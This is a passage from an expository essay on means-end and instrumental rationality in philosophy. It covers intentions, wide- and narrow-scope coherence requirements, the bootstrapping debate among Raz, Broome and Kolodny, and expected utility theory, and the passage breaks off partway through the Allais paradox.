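# Means-end rationality, instrumental rationality, and how imperfect agents fail to pursue their goals

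## What are ends, means and subgoals?

Instrumental rationality consists in taking suitable means to one's ends. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of something, and in most of the literature it is a person. Someone who decides to give up smoking is rational in this sense if she stops buying cigarettes, and irrational if she does nothing about it. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* opens with that case, and hardly anyone would dispute the verdict. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) report in *Practical Reason* that many philosophers have found the requirement to take suitable means the least controversial of the norms that govern action. Some have thought it the only one. If they are right, acting morally is rational only for people whose ends it serves, which is one reason the topic has attracted so much argument.

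Suppose Ines intends to run a marathon in October. She can't run unless she registers by noon on Friday. She also has to get fit enough to finish the course, which she could do by following any of several training plans.

### Ends and subgoals

An end, or goal, is what an agent is trying to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that philosophers use the word sometimes for an action (running the marathon) and sometimes for a state of affairs (Ines's having run it). The difference matters little for Ines, but it matters more for someone who wants a result and does not care who produces it, because people can want almost anything but can intend only what they themselves might do.

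Ines is filling in a form on Thursday night in order to register, and she is registering in order to run a race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), such a chain can end, and perhaps has to end, in something the agent does for its own sake. This last item is a final end, while a subgoal is an end the agent adopts because reaching it serves a further end, as registering serves running. An end can be both. For example, Ines may want to run because she loves long races and also because she hopes this one will get her father to take up running again.

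An agent cares about a subgoal, as such, only for what it leads to. David Hume made this point about means in general in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that willing an action as a means is "only secondary", and that people become indifferent to the action once they discover it would not produce the effect they wanted. If the organisers announced on Wednesday that runners could sign up at the starting line, Friday noon would no longer matter to Ines.

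An agent can also reach a subgoal in a way that prevents them from achieving the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a case from Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is therefore one of his subgoals, but if he achieved it by baking a giant loaf, he would use up the flour for the cake. A training plan would have the same fault if it put Ines in superb condition by August but gave her a stress fracture in September.

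### Means

In everyday speech, the means to an end are often tools or money, but philosophers who write on this subject usually have in mind something the agent does or decides. A means can help bring about the end in several ways. Training causes the fitness that will get Ines to the finish of her marathon. Running the first ten kilometres is part of running the marathon rather than a cause of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. Philosophers call this kind of means constitutive. Registering meets a precondition for the run without causing it or being part of it. Sleeping enough helps by preventing an injury that might have stopped her. Many means only improve the agent's chances of achieving the end.

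Constitutive means matter more than the sonata example suggests, because many ends start out vague. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, mentions a person who wants entertainment and has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. Knowledge of causes will not settle that. Ines may have chosen the marathon in this way, by wanting to do something hard this year and deciding that a marathon would be it. Williams counted such decisions as deliberation, along with arranging one's aims in time so that more of them fit. He thought that merely discovering that an action would cause what one wants was not in itself practical reasoning.

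Registering by Friday noon is a necessary means, because Ines can't run without it. It isn't sufficient, since many people register and never start the race. Any one of the training plans would be sufficient to make her fit enough, so no particular plan is necessary, although following some plan is.

According to Way, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take any necessary means to her end, and so some sufficient means, but not every means there is. He finds it less clear what else it requires. Taking the best means is often sensible, but an agent may rationally choose another. Flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, for example, but a traveller may rationally take a slower route that lets her visit friends. Similarly, Ines may pass over the most efficient training plan if it would use up every Sunday and she has other things to do on Sundays. Her choice among plans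 depends on her other ends, but she must register whichever plan she chooses, as long as she still intends to run.

### Wanting, preferring and intending

If Ines merely wanted to run the marathon, she could let Friday noon pass without being irrational. People want many things that they will never do anything to get. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to own a BMW but doesn't intend to work in the kind of job that would pay for one.

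Philosophers traditionally took a person's ends to be whatever she desires, but in recent years many have taken them to be what she intends. Way explains the change with the example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film that is showing for the last time. She cannot do both, and although there is nothing wrong with wanting to, it would be irrational to intend to, because an intention is a settled commitment to do something.

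Ordinary speakers distinguish desire from intention in much the same way. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) gave participants sentences with the verb missing and asked them to choose among verbs such as "want", "hope", "plan" and "intend". One sentence was about a woman's move to Europe. When it included the detail that she had already given notice, 84 per cent of participants chose a verb of intention. This fell to 41 per cent when the only detail was that the move was for next year, and to 15 per cent when the move was for "some day" and had been her childhood dream.

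Malle and Knobe used this and similar results to build a model of what people look for before they attribute an intention to someone. The state of mind must be about the person's own action, and it must result from reasoning, whereas desires are typically inputs to reasoning. The person must also show commitment, for instance by buying a ticket early, turning down alternatives or telling friends about the decision. Malle and Knobe studied how people classify one another's states of mind, so their findings don't settle what an intention actually is.

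According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, Michael Bratman holds that intentions are parts of plans. An intention controls what the agent does when the time comes. She tends to keep it without reconsidering, and she reasons from it about means. Her plans are usually partial. Ines has settled on the marathon but not on how to train, and she acquires subgoals as she fills in the gaps. In Bratman's view, even her strongest desire would not be enough to guide her planning in this way, because a desire need not commit her to anything. Commitment lets her decide now for moments when she will have no time to think or will think badly, and it lets her future self and other people rely on the decision.

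Preference, unlike wanting or intending, always involves a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the term for a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", whereas calling something desired evaluates that item alone. Ines can prefer a marathon to a triathlon and want neither. She can also be indifferent between two training plans and have to pick one without a preference to guide her. Bratman used such choices to argue against Donald Davidson's view that an intention is an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. He objected that people can choose while knowing that neither option is better. Decision theory nonetheless starts from preferences, and its standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's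 probability.

### Coherence, reasons and false beliefs

Suppose Ines has a heart condition, and her doctor has told her, on good grounds, that a marathon could kill her. Presumably she ought not to register. But if she still intends to run, believes that she has to register by Friday, and on Friday morning has no intention of registering, she is incoherent despite the doctor's warning. Rational coherence depends on how her intentions and beliefs fit together, whereas what she ought to do depends on her reasons, the considerations for and against running.

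In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip show that judging whether a person's reasons support her intention requires different information from judging whether she is coherent. To judge whether her reasons support her intention to go to medical school, an observer needs to know what she knows about her chances of succeeding there, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. The observer needs none of this to see that she is incoherent if she intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. Philosophers call this kind of coherence structural rationality, and they call responsiveness to reasons substantive rationality. Some, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence, while others think that the two kinds are ultimately the same. Those who accept the distinction can say without contradiction that someone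 pursues a terrible end coherently, like the madman in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who intends to start a nuclear war and therefore intends to press the button.

An agent's beliefs may also be false. In Williams's standard example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has. But if the man does drink it, his desire for gin and his belief about the stuff explain the act, just as they would have if the belief had been true. Williams concluded that a desire gives no reason for an action if the agent is wrong about the action's relevance to satisfying it. He added that the drinker acts rationally relative to his false belief.

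A third possibility is to go by the agent's evidence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss Broome's example of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish she has been served contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. Broome takes such cases to show that rationality cannot consist in responding correctly to reasons. His opponents reply that it consists in responding to the reasons one's evidence makes available, and Lois has no evidence of salmonella.

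Ines could miss the registration deadline, and therefore the October marathon, through two kinds of failure. If she believes that registration closes on Sunday and plans to register on Saturday, she has made a factual mistake, but her attitudes are coherent. If she knows that the deadline is noon on Friday and still intends to run, but never forms the intention to register, her attitudes are incoherent.

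### Hume and Kant

Modern positions on reason and the choice of means usually start from Hume or Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason discovers truths, including truths about causes and effects, but never moves anyone to act by itself. The passions supply the impulse and reason only directs it, which is why he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, no preference is contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. When people choose means that will not work, he thought, they have misjudged causes. Philosophers often call the view that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality "Humean", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Hume held it. He finds fault only with false beliefs, so he would find none with Ines if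 she had every fact right and still did not register.

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that reason requires anyone who wills an end to take the means to it. A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something else that the agent wills, and it no longer applies if the agent gives up that end. Kant wrote that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". This condition allows for imperfectly rational agents, who may will an end without willing the means. He thought that reason also issues a categorical imperative, the moral law, which binds people whatever their ends are.

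Neither of them settled the matter, and the later debate centres on three questions. The first is what norm Ines violates when she is incoherent, and whether it requires her to register or she could satisfy it just as well by giving up the marathon. The second is what an agent would be like who met this norm perfectly, without limits of logic, memory, time or will. The third is how agents with those limits come to miss steps that would serve their own goals.

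## How does means-end rationality differ from instrumental rationality?

Means-end rationality requires only that an agent's intention to achieve one end fit with her beliefs about the means and her intention to take them. Instrumental rationality is the wider standard of choosing what best serves all of one's ends together, given one's beliefs. If Ines registers for her marathon on time but believes that the training will ruin everything else she cares about, she is means-end rational but not instrumentally rational.

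### Building the narrow requirement

The rule "intend the means to your ends" should apply only to means that the agent believes are necessary. Otherwise, it would be too demanding, because it would require Ines to follow every training plan that would work.

This requirement is still too demanding. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may believe that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she expects it to happen whether she intends it or not. But she would be irrational if she did not intend to use her instruments, since she is unlikely to use them without intending to. So the requirement should apply only when she believes that intending the means is necessary, not just that the means is necessary. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, makes the same point about the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten and believes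 that she has to be awake at six. If she is getting up at five to feed the corgis, she can rationally have no intention about being awake at six.

Timing matters too. A student who has just begun a doctorate may know that she will have to file the final paperwork, and that she won't file it unless she intends to. She doesn't have to intend it yet, because she can trust herself to form the intention when the dissertation is done. Joseph Raz describes longer delays in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005). Someone might intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years, never form any intention about how to do it, and drop the idea after ten years without ever having been irrational.

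With these additions, an agent is means-end incoherent at a given moment if all of the following hold:

- she intends an end, E;
- she believes that she will achieve E only if she intends, at that moment, to do M;
- she does not intend to do M.

Means-end rationality requires Ines not to be in this state. She could coherently put off registering on Monday, but not at five to twelve on Friday if she still intends to run and knows about the deadline.

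Many writers agree that someone in this state violates some requirement, although some would say so only if she refuses to intend the means, and Sergio Tenenbaum builds his theory on actions instead of intentions. Raz doubts that the state is common. He describes a smoker who believes he can quit only by stopping altogether and is still working up the nerve to do it. Raz thinks this man is not yet irrational. The condition about timing allows for this, as long as the man does not believe that today is his last chance.

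A harder case involves belief without certainty. A man intends to arrive on time and believes that he would have to steal his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do. He also thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. One might argue that he can rationally keep his intention and set off on the bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that arriving on time is only his goal or aim, rather than something he intends. This reply preserves the requirement but relies on a stricter view of what counts as intending something.

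### Wide scope and narrow scope

The definition identifies an incoherent state without settling what Ines has to do about it. Philosophers understand the requirement in two ways, which differ in where they put the words "rationality requires":

- Narrow scope: if you intend E, and believe that you will achieve it only if you now intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that you will achieve it only if you now intend M, you intend M.

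The same people are irrational on both readings, but the readings differ on what rationality requires of them. On the narrow reading, it requires Ines to intend to register. On the wide reading, it requires only that she resolve the incoherence, which she can do by intending to register, giving up the marathon, or ceasing to believe that she has to register now.

On the narrow reading, if Ines has the end and the belief, it follows that rationality requires her to intend to register. Philosophers call this step detachment. On the wide reading, the conclusion doesn't follow, at least not without a further principle. Broome compares the step to a known fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, anyone who runs a marathon runs more than forty kilometres. But if Ines runs a marathon, it doesn't follow that she necessarily runs more than forty kilometres, since she could have stayed at home.

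Critics of the wide reading, including Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, object that it treats the three ways out as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out this symmetry objection. If Ines stopped believing in the deadline merely because she had no intention of filling in the form, she would be coherent again, but hardly by rational means. Giving up the marathon is less suspect, but it looks more like escaping a requirement than complying with one. Similarly, a driver who sells his car no longer has to insure it, but he hasn't met his obligation to insure it by selling it.

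Defenders of the wide reading reply that a ban on a combination of attitudes was not meant to cover how people should revise them. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that Broome and others posit separate norms about which attitudes an agent may base on which. These norms seem enough to deal with the abandoned belief. Wishful thinking is irrational even when no end is at stake, so the means-end requirement does not have to explain why.

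The reply is less conclusive about giving up the end, because Kolodny thinks a rational requirement should guide an agent's reasoning from her current state of mind, and the wide requirement doesn't specify whether Ines should give up the marathon or register for it. Its defenders can say that her reasons settle this. If her doctor has told her that a marathon could kill her, she should become coherent by giving up the race, and it would be odd for a norm of rationality to favour registering.

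The wide reading works best if the requirement concerns a single moment. Suppose it instead linked the end Ines had on Thursday to the means she intends on Friday. By Friday she could no longer change what she intended on Thursday, so she could comply only by intending to register. Kiesewetter and Worsnip make this point about a similar requirement, to intend what one believes one ought to do. But people need time to adjust their attitudes when circumstances change, and a requirement about a single moment would count them as irrational in the meantime, which seems harsh.

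### The wider standard

Ines would be means-end coherent with any of her training plans, so neither reading would help her choose among them. She also couldn't use either reading to decide whether the marathon is worth giving up her Sundays for.

Some philosophers think the usual focus on intentions and necessary means is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Smith and Ralph Wedgwood on this point, and adds that a theory might also cover desires and beliefs about means that are helpful but not necessary. In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, Smith takes instrumental rationality to be coherence between what an agent wants for its own sake and what she believes would bring it about, and argues that it is not a condition on choice or intention. Many such beliefs are about things that no one can do. Ines may want cool weather in October and believe that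 only a north wind would bring it. She then has some cause to want a north wind, though there is nothing for her to intend.

Smith adds that an agent can achieve this coherence locally or more globally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of local coherence without global coherence. A man wants health more than anything else, but out of habit he intends to smoke, and he believes he has to light up to do so. If he then intends to light up, his end, belief and means fit together, so he meets the narrow requirement of means-end rationality. But he is instrumentally irrational overall, because he would not light up if he brought all his desires to bear.

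An agent can also be means-end coherent without being instrumentally rational if they choose a sufficient but poor means to their end. Suppose that a man intends to go to Alaska for a job. He could travel free on a merchant ship, or he could fly, which would cost more than he would earn there. He books the flight. He is means-end coherent because he has taken a sufficient means to his end. But judged by everything he wants, he has chosen badly, since he could have got there for free.

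Breaching the narrow requirement can also leave an agent better off by his own standards. Suppose the smoker intends to have a cigarette this evening, knows that he must go out for a packet before the shop shuts, and stays in his chair. He is incoherent, but he has served his strongest desire better than he would have by going out. Nomy Arpaly has suggested that people sometimes fail to take the means because they unconsciously realise that they should not. Raz accepts that this happens. He thinks that some of these people have really abandoned the end, while others are torn about giving it up and are still irrational, however much one sympathises. A smoker who fully met the wider standard would have dropped the intention to smoke, and so would have been coherent as well.

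An agent is either in the incoherent state or not, but can fall short of the wider standard by degrees. The Alaska traveller falls slightly short of it if the flight leaves him fifty dollars out of pocket, and far short if it leaves him five thousand out of pocket. Daniel Fogal proposes that coherence comes in degrees too. Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain that he replaces strict requirements with rational pressures, which attitudes exert on one another with varying strength.

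Broome also accepts a requirement that lies between the narrow and wide standards, which is that agents intend whatever they believe is the best means to an end they intend. This is plausible only if "best" means best given the agent's other ends. Otherwise the traveller who takes the slow route to Paris in order to see her friends would count as irrational. But the requirement then no longer applies to one end at a time, and it becomes close to the wider standard.

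Writers use these terms differently. The decision theorist Lara Buchak treats "means-end rationality" and "instrumental rationality" as the same thing. Others contrast means-rationality with ends-rationality, which is choosing or revising ends based on the reasons for or against them. Kiesewetter and Worsnip use "instrumental irrationality" as another name for means-end incoherence, but warn that the term has other meanings.

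Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, reserves the word "instrumental" for cases where an agent uses a means, in the everyday sense, to bring about an end. Someone who knocks on a door to respect another person's privacy is not using the knock to produce respect, because in that situation knocking is respecting their privacy. Sylvan also excludes preconditions, such as going to the park to fly a kite there, so Ines's registration would not count as a means. Broome, by contrast, leaves the word "means" out of his formula, which applies to anything the agent believes her end depends on and believes will not happen unless she intends it.

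### Where reasons for the means come from

Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, then he ought to intend it merely because he intends to stay in power. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of them think it is impossible. Broome, who says he learned the point from Michael Bratman, writes that an end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful", and that adopting it gives nobody a reason to pursue it.

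Some philosophers once argued in the opposite direction, starting from the irrationality of not intending the means to one's ends. They inferred that such a person is failing to respond to a reason, and concluded that people's reasons depend on their ends. Kiesewetter and Worsnip credit Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) with an influential objection. Darwall's example is a man who intends to kill someone in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Darwall held that the man is irrational because he breaches a requirement of coherence, and that this does not show he has any reason to use a cleaver.

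If ends don't supply reasons for means, people's reasons to buy tickets and fill in forms must come from something else. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, traces these reasons to the value of what the means would lead to. His Facilitative Principle holds that anyone with an undefeated reason for an action also has a reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the available plans that would make the action possible, whether or not the action is among their ends. Raz imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She still has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she has a reason to buy food.

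For Raz, a reason to pursue an end gives someone a reason to follow a plan for achieving it only if the first reason is undefeated. He supposes that he can see only one of three films tonight. Two are equally good, and both are better than the third, which is still worth seeing. He has a reason to buy a ticket for either of the better films, but no reason to buy one for the third, because his reason to see it is defeated. The plan must also have a reasonable chance of success. A grandson has no reason to buy a plane ticket to visit his grandmother today if an air strike has grounded the planes, even though he still has a reason to visit her.

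Simpler principles about how reasons pass from ends to means also face difficulties. One that sounds obvious is that if someone ought to do something, he ought to take any necessary means to it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tested this in 1986 with the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. If he accepts, he will very probably never write the review, so many people conclude that he ought to decline. But if he ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do. Benjamin Kiesewetter takes this conflict as grounds for keeping the principle.

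Principles about sufficient means have a different problem. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve her pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third substance that also relieves the pain. Giving the second drug would help cause the relief, but there seems to be no reason to give it, however cheap it is.

Ryan Millsap has shown that if reasons pass to both necessary and sufficient means, then anyone with a reason to do one thing has a reason to do everything. Suppose that Ines has a reason to train. She can't train without making it true that she either trains or burns her house down, so she has a reason to make that true. Burning her house down would be sufficient to make it true, so she has a reason to burn her house down.

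Raz's principle makes no reference to what the agent has decided, and *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) objects to theories of that type. People often have several worthwhile ends that they can't combine, and their choice of means ought to follow their choice of end. If Ines could reasonably spend the autumn either running or singing in a choir, and has chosen the choir, paying the marathon's entry fee would be pointless. Raz answers that people's reasons to take the steps in a plan are conditional on their actually following it, though this gives intentions a good deal of weight. Running a marathon on 20 August matters a great deal to someone who is trying to run one every day that month, and much less to anyone else. But a goal makes this difference only if it was worth adopting, so the politician still has no reason to kill.

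### Does the narrow requirement have authority?

The wide reading seems to avoid bootstrapping while keeping the idea that people ought to be coherent. In the politician's case, it implies only that he ought to give up his hold on power, change his belief, or intend the killing. Raz thinks this fails, because a person has a reason to do whatever would bring him into line with a reason he already has. If the politician has a reason to avoid the incoherent combination, and intending the killing would avoid it, then he has a reason to intend the killing.

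Broome replied with a counterexample. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and could do so either by eating the meal in front of you or by killing yourself. Raz's reasoning implies that you have some reason to kill yourself, but Broome thinks you plainly have none. Raz answered that a strong reason against an action does not show that there is no reason for it, and that denying the reason may seem natural only because people seldom mention reasons so weak.

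That defence undermines his original objection, as Schroeder noticed. If it is harmless to say that hunger gives you a tiny, heavily outweighed reason to kill yourself, it should be equally harmless to say that coherence gives the politician such a reason to kill his rival. So Raz's argument does not show that a wide requirement lacks authority.

The case is harder if the politician is psychologically unable to give up either his intention or his belief. He can then be coherent only by intending to kill. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing. Defenders of the wide reading can reject the principle about necessary means, perhaps because of the Professor Procrastinate case. Bratman instead replies that people have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself, which they have reason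 to do for its own sake. Someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life, so he doesn't have this reason to be coherent there.

Bratman concedes that such a man still violates a rational requirement, so Bratman accepts that people have no reason to meet some rational requirements. John Brunero raised a further difficulty. The politician might not know that his end is fixed, and might decide on the killing after careful deliberation. He would then seem to be governing himself, and so would have the unwelcome reason after all.

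Kolodny, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality with Brunero, doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. Even if a general disposition towards coherence is useful, that doesn't give anyone a reason to be coherent on each occasion. He also doubts that the disposition is useful, since people can become coherent by revising the wrong attitude. It is also unclear what kind of reason a reason for coherence could be, since it would have to apply to beliefs and intentions at once. Reasons for belief bear on whether the belief is true, while reasons for intention bear on whether the action is worth doing.

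One alternative is that an incoherent person always has some other failing. If Ines is not going to intend to register, her intention to run is futile. It also takes up time and attention, because she will keep checking her progress and looking for ways to prepare. So she has more reason to have neither intention than to intend the end without the means. This explains why the latter is always a mistake, even when the end is merely permissible, such as a trip to the supermarket that one might as well not make.

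It does not explain why people seem to get something right when they become coherent in the wrong way. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it. She knows that she ought to give up the plan, but she forms the intention to poison the coffee instead. She has gone against her reasons and her own judgement, yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement that she was breaching before. Kolodny has also suggested that the authority of coherence is only apparent, and that when we call someone irrational we are pointing to what she already believes she has reason to do. This case counts against that suggestion too, because the woman believes that she should drop the plan.

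Cognitivists look for the explanation in requirements on belief. R. Jay Wallace argues that anyone who intends an end believes that the end is possible. If she also believes that it is possible only if she intends the means, and is aware that she doesn't intend them, her beliefs conflict. But people are not always aware of what they have failed to intend. Bratman also objects that intending something may involve less belief than cognitivists suppose. He imagines a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to ride on autopilot, and so does not believe that he will stop. Raz adds that falsely believing an action is possible usually does harm by leading people to waste effort on it, which the instrumentally irrational person does not do.

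Raz's own explanation is that such a person has an "executive defect", meaning that she is not functioning well as an agent, whether or not the outcome is good. He denies that this defect is specific to means and ends. One teacher may care about teaching well but be too weak-willed to write the essay comments she knows this requires. Another may know that he should care about teaching but be too weak-willed to start caring. Raz thinks both fail by the same standard, though only the first neglects a means. He concludes that no norms apply only to taking means, and that instrumental rationality as a distinct kind of rationality is a myth.

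David Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, answers that widening the notion would be less drastic than abolishing it. Both teachers have failed to follow their own advice, which differs from being wrong about what is valuable, much as an invalid argument differs from one with false premises. Sobel would count every failure of the first kind as a failure of instrumental rationality. This seems to describe Raz's examples better, although it gives up the idea that the norm is only about means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz's explanation is also incomplete, because saying that someone is functioning badly does not explain the pressure she feels to change her attitudes when she notices that she is incoherent.

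Broome leaves open whether people have any reason to do what rationality requires. He compares rationality to convention, which requires people to shake hands with the right hand but may not give them any reason to. He had earlier written that people ought to intend the necessary means to their ends, but by 2005 he admitted that he was "simply being careless". In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he reported that he could find no satisfactory argument that rational requirements give people reasons, and he rejected the suggestion that they do so by helping people achieve what they ought to achieve.

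Brunero's 2020 book, *Instrumental Rationality*, offers the explanation that incoherence guarantees that one of the agent's attitudes will be unsuccessful. Ines doesn't intend to register, so if she is right that she will run only if she now intends to, her intention to run will fail. If she runs anyway, her belief was false. She can remove the guarantee by registering, giving up the race or changing her belief. Similarly, the politician's incoherence ensures that he will lose power or that he was wrong about what keeping it would take, but this gives him no reason to kill anyone.

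## Is decision theory a theory of taking the means to one's ends?

By the wider standard, Ines should choose whatever best serves all her ends together. This is hard to apply when she doesn't know what her choices will lead to. A demanding training plan may give her a faster race or an injured knee, and she has to weigh these possibilities. Decision theory offers a rule for doing so. Like most decision theorists, Buchak takes it to be a theory of instrumental rationality (*Risk and Tradeoffs*, 2012). Whether it is one depends on what its numbers measure and on why anyone should obey its axioms.

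To apply the standard theory, an agent lists the acts open to her, the states the world might be in, and the outcome that each act would have in each state. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ),

where p(S₁) is the probability of the first state and u(O₁) is the utility of the outcome that A would have in it. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the boat is seaworthy. The year has a utility of 200 for her if it is and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so by this rule she should go.

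### What a representation theorem proves

Few people could say how they arrived at a number like 200. Representation theorems allow decision theorists to start instead from an agent's preferences between options. Such a theorem proves that if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there is a utility function with which the agent weakly prefers X to Y (finds X at least as good as Y) exactly when X has at least as much expected utility. For gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses four axioms. Roughly, they are:

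- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, then she weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same probabilities.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for her, and some other gamble between them is worse.

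Independence is the least familiar of these. Thoma imagines someone who would rather play a game with a 10 per cent chance of winning a pitcher of beer than one with a 20 per cent chance of winning a pint. If she then hears that there may be no game tonight, independence requires her to keep that preference, because what would happen without a game should not affect which game she would rather play.

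The axioms let us assign numerical utilities to outcomes. Suppose Ines prefers running the marathon to watching it, and prefers watching it to spending the day in hospital. We can give running a utility of 1 and hospital a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between watching for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of running and a 30 per cent chance of hospital, then watching has a utility of 0.7. Continuity guarantees that there is a probability at which she is indifferent, and independence guarantees that 0.7 also correctly represents her preferences when watching is a possible outcome of other gambles.

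The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is on a temperature scale. We can therefore say that one difference in utility is twice as large as another, but not that Ines gets twice as much utility from one outcome as from another.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. But it requires agents to have preferences about acts that nobody could perform, such as one that would make the agent very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow.

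Completeness is controversial even for ordinary options. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. Even after thinking hard, he may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, and he doesn't seem irrational. Many decision theorists therefore ask only that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. Several utility functions may then fit her preferences equally well, and maximizing one may require a different choice than maximizing another.

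### Two readings of utility

A representation theorem proves that one can describe an agent as maximising expected utility. It doesn't prove that this is the only possible description, or that the probabilities and utilities correspond to anything in her mind, and philosophers disagree about whether they need to.

Realists think utility measures something the agent has whether or not her preferences satisfy the axioms. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. As a theory of rationality, this would imply that nobody could rationally give up her own pleasure to make another person happier. Modern realists usually take utility to be the strength of a desire instead, and people can strongly desire someone else's happiness.

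On the realist reading, decision theory is about means and ends. Utilities measure how much the agent values her ends, and probabilities measure how likely she thinks each act is to achieve them. She can also fail to follow the rule. If the woman with the boat really has the desires and beliefs that Thoma gives her, and she stays at home, then on this theory she has chosen the worse means, whatever her other preferences are.

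Constructivists think utility is only a convenient summary of preferences. According to Buchak, this view seems to be the more popular among contemporary philosophers. (Many economists also define preference by what people choose.) But if utility is only a summary, "maximise expected utility" is odd advice. An agent who satisfies the axioms already follows it whenever she acts on her preferences, and an agent who violates them has no utility function to maximise. Constructivists therefore tend to read the theory as advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. As Thoma points out, this makes it a theory of coherent preferences or ends rather than of means.

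Realists still have to explain why a rational agent should maximise expected utility, when she might prefer to secure a tolerable outcome. Richard Pettigrew argues that if utility covers everything the agent cares about, it seems sensible for her to be guided by her best estimate of the utility an act will produce. Bruno de Finetti's results imply that this estimate should be the expectation, because any estimate that weights the possibilities differently will be further from the truth than some expectation, whatever happens.

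The weak point is the assumption that the woman with the boat needs an estimate. She could accept that 110 is the best estimate and still stay at home, because she is worried about the 20. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, accepts that expected utility is in some sense an estimate of how a gamble will turn out, but regards this as a formal convenience that is not essential for comparing gambles.

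### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory. Imagine a lottery with a hundred tickets, one of which the organisers will draw at random. The choices are between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
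| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have a million for certain. They also choose D over C, because they will probably win nothing either way, and D offers a much larger prize with only a slightly smaller chance of winning, 10 per cent instead of 11.

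No utilities fit both choices. If someone who prefers A to B is maximising expected utility, then

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m).

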